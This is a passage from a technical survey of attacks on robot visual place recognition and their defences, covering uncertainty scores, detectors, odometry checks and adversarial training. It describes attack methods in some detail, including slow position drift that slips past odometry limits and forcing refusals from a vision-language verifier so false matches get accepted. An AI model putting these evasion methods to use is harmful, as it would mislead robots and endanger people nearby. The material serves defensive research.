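If several stored images match the query almost equally well, the best one is less trustworthy. Miller, Milford and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Lens of Doubt*, measure this without any training. Let s₁ to s₁₀ be the similarities of the ten best candidates, from highest to lowest. Their uncertainty score is

SU = ½ · (average of s₂ to s₁₀) / s₁ + ½ · (median of s₁ to s₁₀) / s₁.

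The score approaches 1 when all ten candidates match equally well. In tests of nine VPR models on six datasets, the area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.92 with the score and 0.84 without it. This area summarizes precision and recall over all possible thresholds. Calculating the score takes 0.03 milliseconds. Comparing local features geometrically reached 0.95 but took 84 milliseconds.

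That measure can make a filter look better than it is. Waheed, Milford and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking Déjà Vu* that a filter that accepts every match scores about as high as the share of matches that were already right. On a set of Pittsburgh images where 92% of matches were right, they found high-scoring filters that accepted 99 to 100% of the wrong matches.

Stored images can also be too close together. On the Office route, they are 5 centimetres apart, so the ten best candidates for a correct match would normally all come from the same half metre and have nearly equal scores. The spread would be informative there only if the robot counted one candidate per stretch of route. Miller and colleagues also expect their score to do worse in extremely repetitive scenes.

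### Uncertainty learned from the image

Yanko and Shavit (2026), in *KappaPlace*, train a small additional network to estimate how reliable each image's descriptor is. They treat descriptors of a place as points scattered around a typical direction, and the network predicts a concentration κ, which is high for a distinctive view and low for, say, a wall of leaves. For a query with descriptor z and concentration κ, and a stored image with z′ and κ′, the uncertainty of the match is

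U = 1 / √(κ² + κ′² + 2κκ′ z·z′),

where z·z′ is the similarity of the two descriptors.

The KappaPlace evaluation groups queries by uncertainty and averages how far each group's success rate deviates from an expected rate, which falls from 100% in the most certain group to 0% in the least certain. On MSLS street images, the average deviation was 0.380 when descriptor distance measured uncertainty and 0.074 with KappaPlace. On AmsterTime, which pairs old and new photographs of Amsterdam, descriptor distance did better, with a deviation of 0.209 compared with 0.310 for KappaPlace.

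U depends little on whether the two images match. If both concentrations are 100, reducing the similarity from 0.9 to 0.5 raises U by 13%, whereas reducing both concentrations to 20 makes U five times as large. The score therefore mostly measures whether the two images are clear and distinctive, so a wrong match between two distinctive images looks reliable. An attacker who overwrites the descriptor does not change the query's κ, because the network calculates κ from the image features.

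### Where to set the threshold

Every such score needs a threshold, and a threshold that works on one route may fail on the next. *Quantile Transfer for Reliable Operating Point Selection in Visual Place Recognition* (Rajani, Milford and Fischer, 2026) sets the threshold for a new route using a short drive whose correct matches are known. On that drive, the method finds the similarity θ that accepts the most matches without accepting a wrong one, and records the share q of all query-database similarities at or below θ. On the new route, it sets the threshold at the similarity that has the same share q below it.

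Averaged over seven VPR models, the robot accepted no wrong match in 53.1% of the test route segments on MSLS, up from 3.7% with an earlier method. On RobotCar, the share rose from 22.3% to 35.0%. On Nordland, with autumn and summer images, it fell slightly, from 53.7% to 51.9%. The method aims for perfect precision but missed it in about half or more of the segments on each dataset.

A threshold that gives perfect precision can also reject many correct matches. *Beyond Appearance* (2026) tested VPR in two forests, where the best model found the right place for 79.0% and 59.7% of the queries. With a threshold strict enough to exclude every wrong match, recall was 40.7% in one forest and 7.3% in the other.

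Setting the threshold so that it always accepts the same proportion of query-database pairs is risky under attack. If an attack lowers the similarities along the whole route, the threshold falls with them. A fixed threshold would reject more of the altered queries.

### What an attack does to these signals

A query partly copied from a stored image resembles two places. The table applies the simple model of this attack to Miller and colleagues' score. It assumes that a query has a similarity of 0.8 to its true place and 0.4 to all others, and that each place has one stored image.

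| Share copied | Best match | Its similarity | Second-best divided by best | SU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | true place | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 45% | copied place | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 50% | copied place | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| 70% | copied place | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Just after an attack pushes the wrong place above the right one, their similarity scores are nearly equal, so the ratio of the second-best similarity to the best is close to 1, a clear warning sign. SU rises much less because it averages over ten candidates, and the other eight are irrelevant. In Miller and colleagues' tests on natural errors, however, a score based only on the two best candidates did worse than SU, so a robot that expects this attack may need both scores.

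Copying more makes the attack harder to detect. At 70%, SU returns to its normal value and the wrong match has a higher similarity than a genuine one. Replaying a full descriptor from an earlier query would produce normal values for both scores. The score spread therefore works best against an attacker who copies as little as possible to stay hidden.

The integrity monitor might even rate the copied place more highly, because the difference between the query's descriptor and the best match is exactly zero wherever the attacker has copied a number. A network trained only on natural matches could treat such small differences as a sign of a good match, but training on attacked queries could teach it to treat them as a sign of a wrong one.

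Attacks that follow the model's gradients are probably harder to detect. Rank-PGD, the 20-step attack on SuperVLAD and BoQ, keeps widening the gap between the wrong place and the right one even after the wrong one ranks first. The right place may then drop out of the ten best candidates, leaving no sign of a close result. Malone and colleagues also suspect that gradient attacks produce more natural-looking descriptors, which would make them harder to detect. A single-step attack computed on another model is more likely to put the wrong place first by a suspiciously narrow margin.

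### Comparing the images again

All these scores use numbers that the VPR model produced or that the attacker may have altered. Waheed and colleagues instead give the query image and the matched image to a vision-language model, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images and text. They tell it to compare permanent structures, ignore traffic and weather, and assume the places differ unless there is strong evidence that they are the same.

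With Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four models tested, the share of accepted matches that were correct rose from 74.7% to 91.2%, averaged over five VPR models and six datasets. The share of queries with a correct match that the robot could use fell by less than one percentage point. The check took 6.9 seconds per query with Gemini 3 Flash and 1.9 seconds with GPT-4.1. Both are much too slow to check ten images per second, but could be acceptable for loop closures, which are rare and can damage the whole map if wrong.

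This check should work well against an altered descriptor or an invisible change to the pixels, because the two photographs would still show different places. It would be less reliable against identical posters in two similar corridors. An attacker could also target the vision-language model. In the tests, the robot kept the match whenever the model returned a refusal or an invalid reply, so causing either one would be enough to get a false match accepted. Rejecting the match in such cases would be safer.

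### Agreement between successive frames

Sequence matching adds up the descriptor distances of several successive frames, since a moving robot passes neighbouring places in order. If D(r, c) is the distance between stored image r and query c, the total for four frames is

D(r, c) + D(r − 1, c − 1) + D(r − 2, c − 2) + D(r − 3, c − 3).

Sequence matching assumes that the robot passes the stored images at the same rate as on the first drive, and it can make results worse when the robot does not. Hussaini, Fischer and Milford (2025), in *Improving Visual Place Recognition with Sequence-Matching Receptiveness Prediction*, trained a network to recognise such failures from the pattern of distances. Removing the matches the network flagged reduced the area above the precision-recall curve, a measure of error, by an average of 26.8%. Results improved for 15 of 21 combinations of model and dataset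 and got worse for two. Replacing the flagged matches with lower-ranked candidates gave worse results than removing them.

False matches scattered along the route each support a different sequence, while the unaltered frames all support the true one. With four frames, even a full replay of one old descriptor would normally not be enough to change the result. The attacker would have to alter more than half of the frames and make them match false places in the right order.

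The history method of Claxton and colleagues has a different weakness, because it relies on a single match out of about 30. In the model above, copying up to two thirds of a stored descriptor produces a weaker match than an unaltered query does, so the robot would usually ignore it. But if the monitor accepted a false match that was better than all the genuine ones, such as one made by copying the whole descriptor, the robot would use it for the next 1.5 metres, even if every later image was unaltered.

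### Recovering the right position

Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *Recovering from Pose-Selection Failures in Repeated Visual Localization*, had more success with replacing wrong matches. Their systems calculate several possible camera positions for each image and normally choose the one supported by the most matched points, which can be wrong in repetitive buildings. The method fits straight lines to the last five outputs, leaving out one output each time, and extends them to forecast the current position. With b as the chosen position, a as an alternative and p as a forecast, it calculates

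g = (|b − p| − |a − p|) / (|b − p| + |a − p|).

The method switches to the alternative only if g is at least 0.899 for every forecast that fits the past outputs well. This means the alternative must be about 19 times closer to the forecast than the original choice is. Suppose the last outputs were 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 metres, and the system now chooses 63 metres, with 13.2 metres as an alternative. The forecast is 13 metres, so g is 0.99 and the method switches.

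On 2,620 indoor images from one floor of a building in the NAVER Gangnam dataset, the method corrected 97 failures and made six correct results wrong. On another dataset, it corrected 16 failures and introduced 12 new errors. It needs no odometry and takes less than a millisecond.

The forecasts are reliable only if the past outputs are correct. If an attacker has already shifted all five past outputs by 50 metres, they still form a perfect line, and the method would reject the true position in favour of a false one. The method introduced seven errors across three test sets with one of the localisation systems that Kim and colleagues tested, and each error followed two to five wrong stored positions. The method also performs poorly after interruptions. When Kim and colleagues removed the ten outputs before each of 2,500 test images, it corrected only five failures and spoiled 17 correct results.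 An attacker could therefore block localisation for a while and then present a false position.

### Odometry and slow deception

Wheel odometry does not depend on the camera, so it can expose a false position even if all the recent matches agree with one another. If the matched position jumps from 12 to 63 metres within a tenth of a second, the wheel readings will show that the robot did not travel that far. A poster or an altered image does not affect these readings, although an attacker inside the robot's software might falsify both the readings and the matches.

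A check against wheel odometry has to allow for small errors, so an attacker can shift the position estimate gradually. Suppose the robot accepts any estimate within 0.5 metres of the position predicted from its previous estimate and wheel odometry. An attacker who adds 0.4 metres of error with each image passes every check, and at ten images per second the error grows by 4 metres per second. The first shifts are easy because neighbouring stored images look almost the same, but later ones have to make the camera's view match an increasingly distant place.

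The robot can limit the damage by comparing each estimate with an older, trusted position. If its wheel measurements drift by 2% of the distance driven, then after driving 50 metres from that position it can reject any estimate more than 1.5 metres from the expected one, which covers 1 metre of drift plus the same 0.5-metre allowance. The attacker can no longer add up small shifts, but the limit widens as the robot drives. After 500 metres it is 10.5 metres, enough for the robot to mistake one corridor for its neighbour. To narrow the limit again, the robot needs a position from a source the attacker does not control.

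### A second sensor

A second sensor can provide a position to check the match against. Satellite navigation gives an absolute position outdoors, and a laser scanner can compare the shape of the surroundings with a map. Changing the camera's images affects neither. A second camera offers less protection, because the same adversarial poster can appear in both cameras' images and both may feed the same VPR model.

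When two sensors disagree, the disagreement shows that one of them is wrong but not which one. The robot can stop or continue on odometry for a while. With three independent sensors, it can follow the majority, and an attacker then has to cause the same error in two of them.

A coordinated attack can defeat a monitor that compares the camera's position estimate with satellite positioning and wheel odometry, though this is difficult. The attacker must falsify the satellite signal and make the camera match places with the same offset, so that the two positions agree. The offset must also grow slowly enough to stay within the drift allowed for the wheels. Adding a laser scanner would help if its map is intact and the false place has a different shape, but the scanner could not distinguish two identical corridors.

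## Detecting tampered images when the attacker adapts

An attack detector checks the image, or the network's response to it, for traces of tampering, which an integrity monitor does not do. Nobody appears to have built one for VPR, so the evidence on real detectors comes from image classifiers, image search, cars and robot arms.

### Where tampering leaves traces

The simplest detectors measure properties of the image. Malone and colleagues list contrast, homogeneity (how alike neighbouring pixels are) and entropy (how unpredictable pixel values are). A patch with two equally common brightness values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with 64 has 6 bits. A densely patterned poster on a white wall would therefore stand out. A change of one brightness level probably would not, because ordinary camera noise has a similar effect.

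Other detectors examine activations, the numbers that a network's internal layers produce for an image. The designer records activations for many ordinary images, and the detector flags a query whose activations are far from those recorded. This approach assumes that any attack that produces a wrong answer also produces unusual activations. *GraphRectify* (2026) presents a way to move such a detector from one network to another, which could save developers from building a new one for every VPR model.

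Detectors can also compare the network's output before and after compressing or smoothing the image. An adversarial change depends on precise pixel values, so smoothing tends to disrupt it more than it disrupts the scene.

### Blurring a query, step by step

*Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval* (Xiao, Wang and Gao, 2023) presents the detector closest to VPR. It protects an image search engine that compresses descriptors to short binary codes. One of its three checks blurs the query, and that check would work almost unchanged on a VPR descriptor.

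The robot computes the query's descriptor, replaces each pixel with the average of the three-by-three block around it, and computes a second descriptor from the blurred image. It then measures the distance between the two descriptors. If the attacker has moved nine neighbouring values by one brightness level each, in unrelated directions, averaging typically reduces the change to a third of a level. Doors and walls look nearly the same after blurring. The robot flags the query if the distance exceeds a threshold, which the designer sets beforehand so that the robot flags, for example, 5% of unattacked images.

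Suppose the threshold for the office robot is 0.10. The blurred and attacked descriptors in the table are invented.

| Query | Descriptor | After blurring | Distance between the two | Best match before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (0.48, 0.80, 0.36) | (0.52, 0.78, 0.35) | 0.046 | corridor, corridor |
| Attacked | (0.28, 0.76, 0.59) | (0.44, 0.79, 0.43) | 0.228 | kitchen, corridor |

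The robot accepts the unaltered query and flags the attacked one. This check would not detect a poster, because blurring does not remove its effect. The check is unnecessary if the attacker has overwritten numbers in the descriptor but left the image alone. The robot can then recompute the descriptor from the image and compare the two versions, as long as the attacker does not control that computation too.

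Another of Xiao and colleagues' checks measures how far the query's code is from its best matches, because a non-targeted attack tends to push the code away from all of them. Their last check relies on a side effect of rounding descriptors to binary codes, so it does not apply to uncompressed descriptors.

With a false positive rate of 5%, blurring alone missed 26.9% of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and all three checks together missed 0.4%. These attacks were not designed to evade the detector. When Xiao and colleagues designed an attack against all three checks, the detection rate fell to about 40%. Evading the checks also made the attack harder, and about 45% of attempts succeeded. If the detection rate applies to those successful attempts, about 27% of all attempts misled the search engine undetected. The team tried only a limited range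 of settings, so a better attack might do more damage.

### Ten detectors defeated

A test with fixed attacks measures only how well a detector recognises attackers who are not trying to avoid it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers, which used image statistics, activations, blurring or separately trained detection networks. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them. All ten failed against an attacker who knew how they worked.

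One detector caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker who knew about it always succeeded, with changes to the image only about 10% larger. A detector based on activations failed on CIFAR-10 even against an unaware attacker, because it rated 80% of the attacked images as more normal than the originals. The blur check removed 80% of the weakest attacks, but an attacker who allowed for the blur did not need to make larger changes.

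The most resilient detector made random changes inside the network and flagged images for which the output varied. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the altered images. After they corrected a flaw in the attack, it succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the corrected attack needed changes about five times as large as without the detector, but these were still invisible. A detector may therefore withstand an adaptive attack only because the attack was poor.

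Later defences fared little better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers broke seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, and all 13 that another team examined from 2018 to 2020.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as recognition

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) offers a mathematical reason for these failures. Its theorem concerns classifiers that can reject an image instead of labelling it. Such a classifier is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the unaltered image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. If it is robust on a certain share of images, one can build a classifier without a reject option that labels at least the same share correctly under every change up to ε/2. The new classifier is also at least as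 accurate on unaltered images.

If the original system accepts an image, the new classifier keeps the system's label. If the system rejects the image, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 for an image that the system accepts, and uses that image's label. Such an image always exists, because the unaltered original is within ε/2. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label must be right.

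The search would take far too long in practice, so the theorem does not rule out robust detection. It shows that a robust detector could be turned into a robust but slow classifier, and researchers have made limited progress on robust classification. Tramèr argues that a lack of computing time has not been the obstacle. "Nearly" refers to the factor of two, since detecting changes of up to 8/255 corresponds to classifying correctly under changes of up to 4/255. The proof also needs a measure of distance under which the size of two combined changes never exceeds the sum of their separate sizes. The usual measure of a poster, the area it covers, does not qualify.

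Tramèr used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the results implied a slow classifier far better than any known one. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance where the best known one reached 30%. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks.

The theorem also holds for retrieval with a fixed database, although Tramèr does not discuss this case. The proof requires only a set of correct answers for each original image, not a list of classes. In VPR, the correct answers are the stored images within the tolerance. If every accepted query within ε of the original matches one of them, the same search finds a correct match for every query altered by up to ε/2.

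This makes even a mediocre detector hard to achieve. Suppose a VPR model matches 90% of unaltered queries correctly, and a detector has a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25% against the worst possible attack on each query at a budget of 2/255. Wrong matches, missed attacks and false alarms then affect at most 10 + 25 + 25 = 60% of the queries. The model and detector together are robust on at least 40%, which implies that a slow VPR system exists with a Recall@1 of at least 40% at 1/255. The released SuperVLAD and BoQ models kept a Recall@1 of at most 0.2% at 1/255.

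The same theorem applies to a detector that also uses wheel odometry, but it is much less discouraging in that case. It implies only that a robot with the same odometry could estimate its position robustly, which is far easier than doing so from the image alone. Detectors that use information the attacker can't tamper with therefore have a better chance.

### Detection results from 2025 and 2026

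In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked each detector directly. Their own detector is a second network that checks the classifier's answer and was trained on examples designed to fool both networks. The table gives the share of successful attacks detected at a false positive rate of about 5%. In the first two columns of results, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255. In the last column, the limit was on the total change to the image, a kind of attack their detector had not been trained on.

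| Image set | Best older detector | New detector | New detector, other kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6% | 38.8% | 2.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.4% | 41.7% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 0.2% | 46.9% | 62.0% |

The older detectors, which use activations or the classifier's confidence, were nearly useless. The new detector is much better but still misses more than half of the attacks it was trained to detect.

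A detector like this could still help a robot that compares how often images are flagged at two speeds. With the SVHN rates, the robot in the simulated experiment would flag about 9% of images at the safe speed and 31% at the unsafe one. A ten-image trial would then pick the safe speed about 90% of the time, compared with 91% for the 75/25 detector. Discarding flagged images would help less. If the attacker altered 40% of the images at either speed, 29% of the remaining images would be altered ones, compared with 18% for the 75/25 detector. These figures assume that misses are independent and that the rates carry over from house numbers to VPR, which nobody has tested.

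Detectors for vehicles often check whether several sources agree. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of two vision models that find objects in different ways. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compare images from three overlapping cameras and across successive frames in a driving simulator. They trained their detector on three fixed attacks and suggest that adaptive attacks may be impractical in real time. This argument is weak because an attacker can prepare a universal pattern or a poster in advance.

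*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers attacks that delay or reorder sensor data. Its detector compares camera and laser data. Under randomly timed attacks, it had an AUC of 0.92 on one driving dataset and 0.88 on another. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives an attacked input a higher score than an unattacked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The paper warns that such detectors may fail against adaptive attacks and recommends counters that reveal old data, which could help a VPR system recognise a replayed image or descriptor.

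Wang, Xu and Li (2026) report the strongest results on a robot in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. They protect robot arms controlled by a neural network that receives camera images and written instructions. Their detector uses sensors in the joints to determine where the arm should appear in the image, then compares this with where the network's visual features place it. The table gives average AUCs in simulation for one control network, OpenVLA, and two fixed attacks.

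| Detector | What it examines | Adversarial patch | Picture of a second arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | entropy | 0.953 | 0.501 |
| Deep kNN | activations | 0.990 | 0.781 |
| Feature Squeezing | output before and after changing the image | 0.932 | 0.533 |
| Wang and colleagues | joint sensors and image | 0.992 | 0.974 |

All four detection methods recognised the patch, but entropy and Feature Squeezing did no better than chance against a natural-looking second arm. In a test on a real arm, the robot completed its task in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and in 5 of 20 with a patch in view. In 20 further trials, the detector recognised the attack every time, and masking the suspicious image regions let the robot complete its task in 16.

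Wang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack in simulation. The better it avoided detection, the less it affected the robot, until it did little more than random noise. They tested this on only one control network and one group of tasks, so a stronger attack may exist. The detector cannot recognise attacks that don't change how the arm looks. A wheeled robot seldom sees itself, but its odometry could provide a similar check by predicting how the view should change.

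### Few attacks, many false alarms

In Malone and colleagues' experiment, the attacker altered about 40% of the images. At that rate, if a detector flags 75% of attacked images and 25% of the others, two thirds of its flags are correct. A robot recording ten images per second would collect 10,000 in about 17 minutes. If the attacker altered 1% of those, the same detector would flag 75 of the 100 attacked images and 2,475 of the 9,900 others, so about 3% of its flags would be correct.

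| True / false positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% / 25% | 75 | 2,475 | 2.9% |
| 95% / 5% | 95 | 495 | 16.1% |
| 42% / 5% | 42 | 495 | 7.8% |
| 25% / 1% | 25 | 99 | 20.2% |

The last two rows use the rates of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector on SVHN at two thresholds. The stricter threshold misses more attacks, but its alarms are more than twice as likely to be correct. At a true positive rate of 75%, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.8% for half of the alarms to be correct.

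Grouping images helps if the attacks come in bursts. Suppose the 100 attacked images fill five of the 500 blocks of 20 images, and the robot raises an alarm when the 75/25 detector flags at least ten images in a block. On average, there would be five correct alarms and about seven false ones, so 42% of the alarms would be correct instead of 2.9%. These figures hold only if the detector's errors are independent, but low sun could cause false positives in every image of a block.

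### What a sound test would report

A detector can score well on a single summary number, such as AUC, and still be useless. Against the attack in the last column of the SVHN results, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector had an AUC of 0.72, but at a false positive rate of 5% it caught only 2.4% of the attacks, fewer than random flagging would catch. A test should therefore report the full curve of true against false positives, and Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. The designer should set the threshold in advance, using separate, unattacked images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does this for a target false positive rate of 2%, then tests the detector on other datasets and unfamiliar attacks.

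The attacks should include adaptive ones that aim to mislead the VPR model and the detector together. Evaluators must also show that these attacks are strong, because some defences only make the gradients uninformative, so the attack fails even though a harmful change exists. Kira and colleagues checked for this flaw, called gradient masking, by repeating their attacks with stronger search methods. The true positive rate should cover only attacks that move the position estimate beyond the tolerance. Otherwise a detector could score well by catching flat and random changes to the descriptor, which rarely do any harm. Because evading detection can weaken an attack, the results should also include the share of all attempts that both misled the robot and escaped detection.

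Tests should also include unattacked images taken at night and in glare, rain and crowds. Camera noise in the dark is a particular risk for the blur check, because blurring removes the noise, which may shift the descriptor as much as an attack would. Wang and colleagues changed the lighting and background without readjusting their detector, and its AUC stayed above 0.9 for every attack. Long runs without attacks would show how often false alarms interrupt a robot's work. At ten images per second, even a 1% false positive rate means 360 flagged images per hour.

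The delay before an alarm includes the computation time and the time needed to collect enough images. Xiao and colleagues' search, including detection, took less than 50 milliseconds per query, so it would finish before the next image arrived. An alarm that requires 20 images takes two seconds. In that time, the Office robot drives 1 metre and a car at 50 kilometres per hour drives 28 metres.

Finally, the test should measure along-track error with and without the detector, using attacks adapted to each case. If that error excludes position estimates the detector rejects, the test must also measure how far the robot drives without a position.

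## Training the recognition model to resist attack

A designer can also change the recognition model itself, so that an altered image still matches the right place. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the computer attacks the model's own training images and then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

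where θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its right answer, δ for a change within the perturbation budget and L for the loss. The inner maximisation is an attack such as PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces. The computer has to repeat the attack at every training step, because each adjustment of the weights changes which alterations work.

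Adversarial training has lasted better than most defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and attributed the apparent strength of seven to misleading gradients. The other two were both forms of adversarial training.

For retrieval, the attack has to target a ranking. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021), the attack pulls the descriptors of a correct and an incorrect image together, and training then pushes them apart. According to Kira and colleagues, earlier methods of this kind used small networks and lost about 15 to 26 points of Recall@1 on clean photographs of birds and products. Their method, anchored rank-adversarial fine-tuning (ARAFT), is the first trained defence for VPR.

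### The three loss terms

ARAFT starts from a released model, SuperVLAD or BoQ, and continues training all its weights on street images. Each batch holds four images of each of 20 places. The first image of a place serves as the query. The "hardest" right image is the one of the same place whose descriptor is farthest from the query's, and the wrong images are the five closest from other places. Five steps of rank-PGD then alter the query by up to 4/255, trying to bring a wrong image closer than the hardest right one. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

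L = L_clean + L_rank + ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖².

Here x is the original query, x′ is the attacked query, f is the model being trained, and f₀ is a frozen copy of the released model. L_clean is the released model's original training loss, calculated on unaltered images.

L_rank depends on a smoothed version of the right image's rank. If d₊ is the attacked query's distance to the hardest right image and d₁ to d₅ are its distances to the wrong ones, this rank is

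r = 1 + Σ σ((d₊ − dₖ) / 0.05),

where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Each wrong image that is clearly closer than the right one adds about 1. The loss is 0.01 · ln(1 + exp((r − 1.5) / 0.05)), which is almost zero below a rank of 1.5 and grows steadily above it. Suppose the right image is at 0.50 and the wrong ones are at 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. Then r is 1.87 and the loss is 0.074. If training moves the closest wrong image to 0.55, r falls to 1.41 and the loss to 0.0015.

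If training protected only the closest image of the right place, the loss would fall to zero as soon as that image was safe from attack, and the model would learn nothing from most queries. Protecting that one image would still be enough for a correct match, because a match is correct if any image of the right place ranks first.

The last term, the anchor, penalises the distance between the attacked query's descriptor and the one the released model gave the unaltered query. In the office with four stored images, the query's descriptor had to shift by 0.157 before the kitchen could replace the corridor as the best match. If the stored descriptors stayed the same and training kept the anchor term below 0.024, roughly the square of that shift, for every change within the attack budget, no such attack could succeed on this query.

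*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced the anchor and applied it to CLIP, a network that several vision-language models use to process images. The paper compared this method with adversarial training on labelled images, testing both in the vision-language model LLaVA. LLaVA's average score on four tasks was 76.2 with the original CLIP, 65.0 with the anchored version and 55.2 with the version trained on labels. Under attack at 4/255, the scores were 1.0, 26.3 and 24.0 respectively.

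### Attack strength and the choice of checkpoint

Training a pretrained network against full-strength attacks from the first step can ruin it. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) trained a pretrained network to tell aircraft types apart. When they fixed the attack strength at 4/255, its accuracy was 7.7% on unaltered images and 4.8% under attack. When they started without attacks and raised the strength gradually, it reached 73.8% and 32.0%.

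ARAFT therefore trains for one epoch without attacks, then raises the attack budget from 0.4/255 to 4/255 over five epochs. Ngnawé and colleagues attribute the failures to a delay in learning the new task, but a released VPR model has already been trained for its task, so the gradual increase may matter less here. The published ablations do not include a run without it.

Every three epochs, Kira and colleagues tested the model on 2,000 validation queries from Copenhagen and San Francisco. They averaged its Recall@1 under attacks at 2/255 and 4/255 to get a robust score. They then chose the checkpoint, or saved version of the model, with the highest robust score among those that had lost at most five points of clean Recall@1. They set this limit before the experiments. If no checkpoint met it, they counted the released model as the result.

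The baseline was plain adversarial training with the same attack and schedule but a simpler ranking loss and no anchor. The table gives the best robust score within each limit.

| Permitted loss of clean Recall@1 | SuperVLAD, plain | SuperVLAD, ARAFT | BoQ, plain | BoQ, ARAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0% | 47.3% | 0% | 55.3% |
| 10 points | 21.7% | 47.3% | 28.7% | 55.3% |
| no limit | 56.1% | 47.3% | 58.3% | 55.3% |

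ARAFT's scores are the same in every row because its most robust checkpoint already met the strictest limit, losing 4.6 points on clean images with SuperVLAD and 4.7 with BoQ. Plain training had no checkpoint that lost five points or less, and it overtook ARAFT only after losing 14.3 points with SuperVLAD and 13.0 with BoQ.

After three epochs, when the training attacks had reached only about a third of their full strength, SuperVLAD had already lost 9.5 points with plain training and 2.2 with ARAFT. A ranking loss does not penalize a rearrangement of descriptors that keeps the right image ahead, even if it spoils the original model's good matches elsewhere.

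The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to plain training. Kira and colleagues tried two learning rates for it but report no runs with a smaller weight on its ranking loss or with weaker attacks. Either change might have produced a checkpoint within the limit, though perhaps not a very robust one.

### Results on the test sets

Kira and colleagues then attacked the chosen models with a stronger, 100-step version of the rank attack. The released models had lost almost all their performance even at a perturbation size of 1/255.

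| Model | Test set | Clean, released | Clean, ARAFT | ARAFT at 2/255 | ARAFT at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD | MSLS | 68.9% | 59.4% | 38.0% | 14.8% |
| SuperVLAD | Pitts30k | 92.3% | 90.7% | 76.4% | 50.1% |
| SuperVLAD | SPED | 90.0% | 68.9% | 45.1% | 22.4% |
| SuperVLAD | Nordland | 85.7% | 68.7% | 24.7% | 3.7% |
| BoQ | MSLS | 74.5% | 65.1% | 45.5% | 21.7% |
| BoQ | Pitts30k | 93.7% | 91.3% | 78.8% | 54.0% |
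| BoQ | SPED | 92.6% | 69.0% | 47.5% | 23.6% |
| BoQ | Nordland | 90.7% | 71.9% | 27.6% | 4.9% |

On the Pittsburgh streets, the defence gives fairly strong protection and lowers performance only slightly. On the Nordland railway, it lowers performance by 17 to 19 points and gives almost no protection at 4/255. Kira and colleagues tuned all the settings on SuperVLAD and applied them unchanged to BoQ, so the method does not depend on one model's design.

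These figures also make a robust 75/25 detector seem more achievable. By Tramèr's theorem, a detector that worked at 2/255 would imply a Recall@1 of at least 40% at 1/255, and ARAFT averages more than 40% even at 2/255.

Without the five-point limit, plain training is the stronger defence against larger changes. The table averages the four test sets.

| Model | Training | Clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
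|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD | plain | 61.7% | 46.4% | 32.0% |
| SuperVLAD | ARAFT | 71.9% | 46.1% | 22.8% |
| BoQ | plain | 63.4% | 47.2% | 31.6% |
| BoQ | ARAFT | 74.3% | 49.8% | 26.0% |

Under attacks at 8/255, twice the strength used in training, ARAFT kept between 0.0% and 6.4% and plain training kept between 0.4% and 31.0%, depending on the model and test set. Based on the averages, plain training gives more correct matches overall only if the attacker alters more than 53% of the images for SuperVLAD, or 66% for BoQ, at 4/255.

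### Which parts of the method matter

Kira and colleagues ran the ablations on SuperVLAD only, changing one part of the method at a time. Each cell gives Recall@1 at 4/255, followed by clean Recall@1 in brackets.

| Variant | MSLS | Nordland |
|---|---|---|
| ARAFT | 14.8% (59.4%) | 3.7% (68.7%) |
| Protects the closest right image | 10.3% (60.4%) | 2.4% (70.4%) |
| Closest right image, simpler ranking loss | 10.9% (59.7%) | 2.6% (71.4%) |
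| Closest right image, no anchor | 19.8% (50.0%) | 8.0% (58.0%) |
| Anchor twice as strong | 11.8% (60.4%) | 3.4% (71.0%) |

Protecting the hardest correct image raised the validation score by 5.2 points, while repeated runs differed by at most 1.1. It also helped on all four test sets. The smoothed rank seems to matter little, because a simpler loss did equally well when protecting the closest correct image. Nobody has tried the simpler loss with the hardest correct image.

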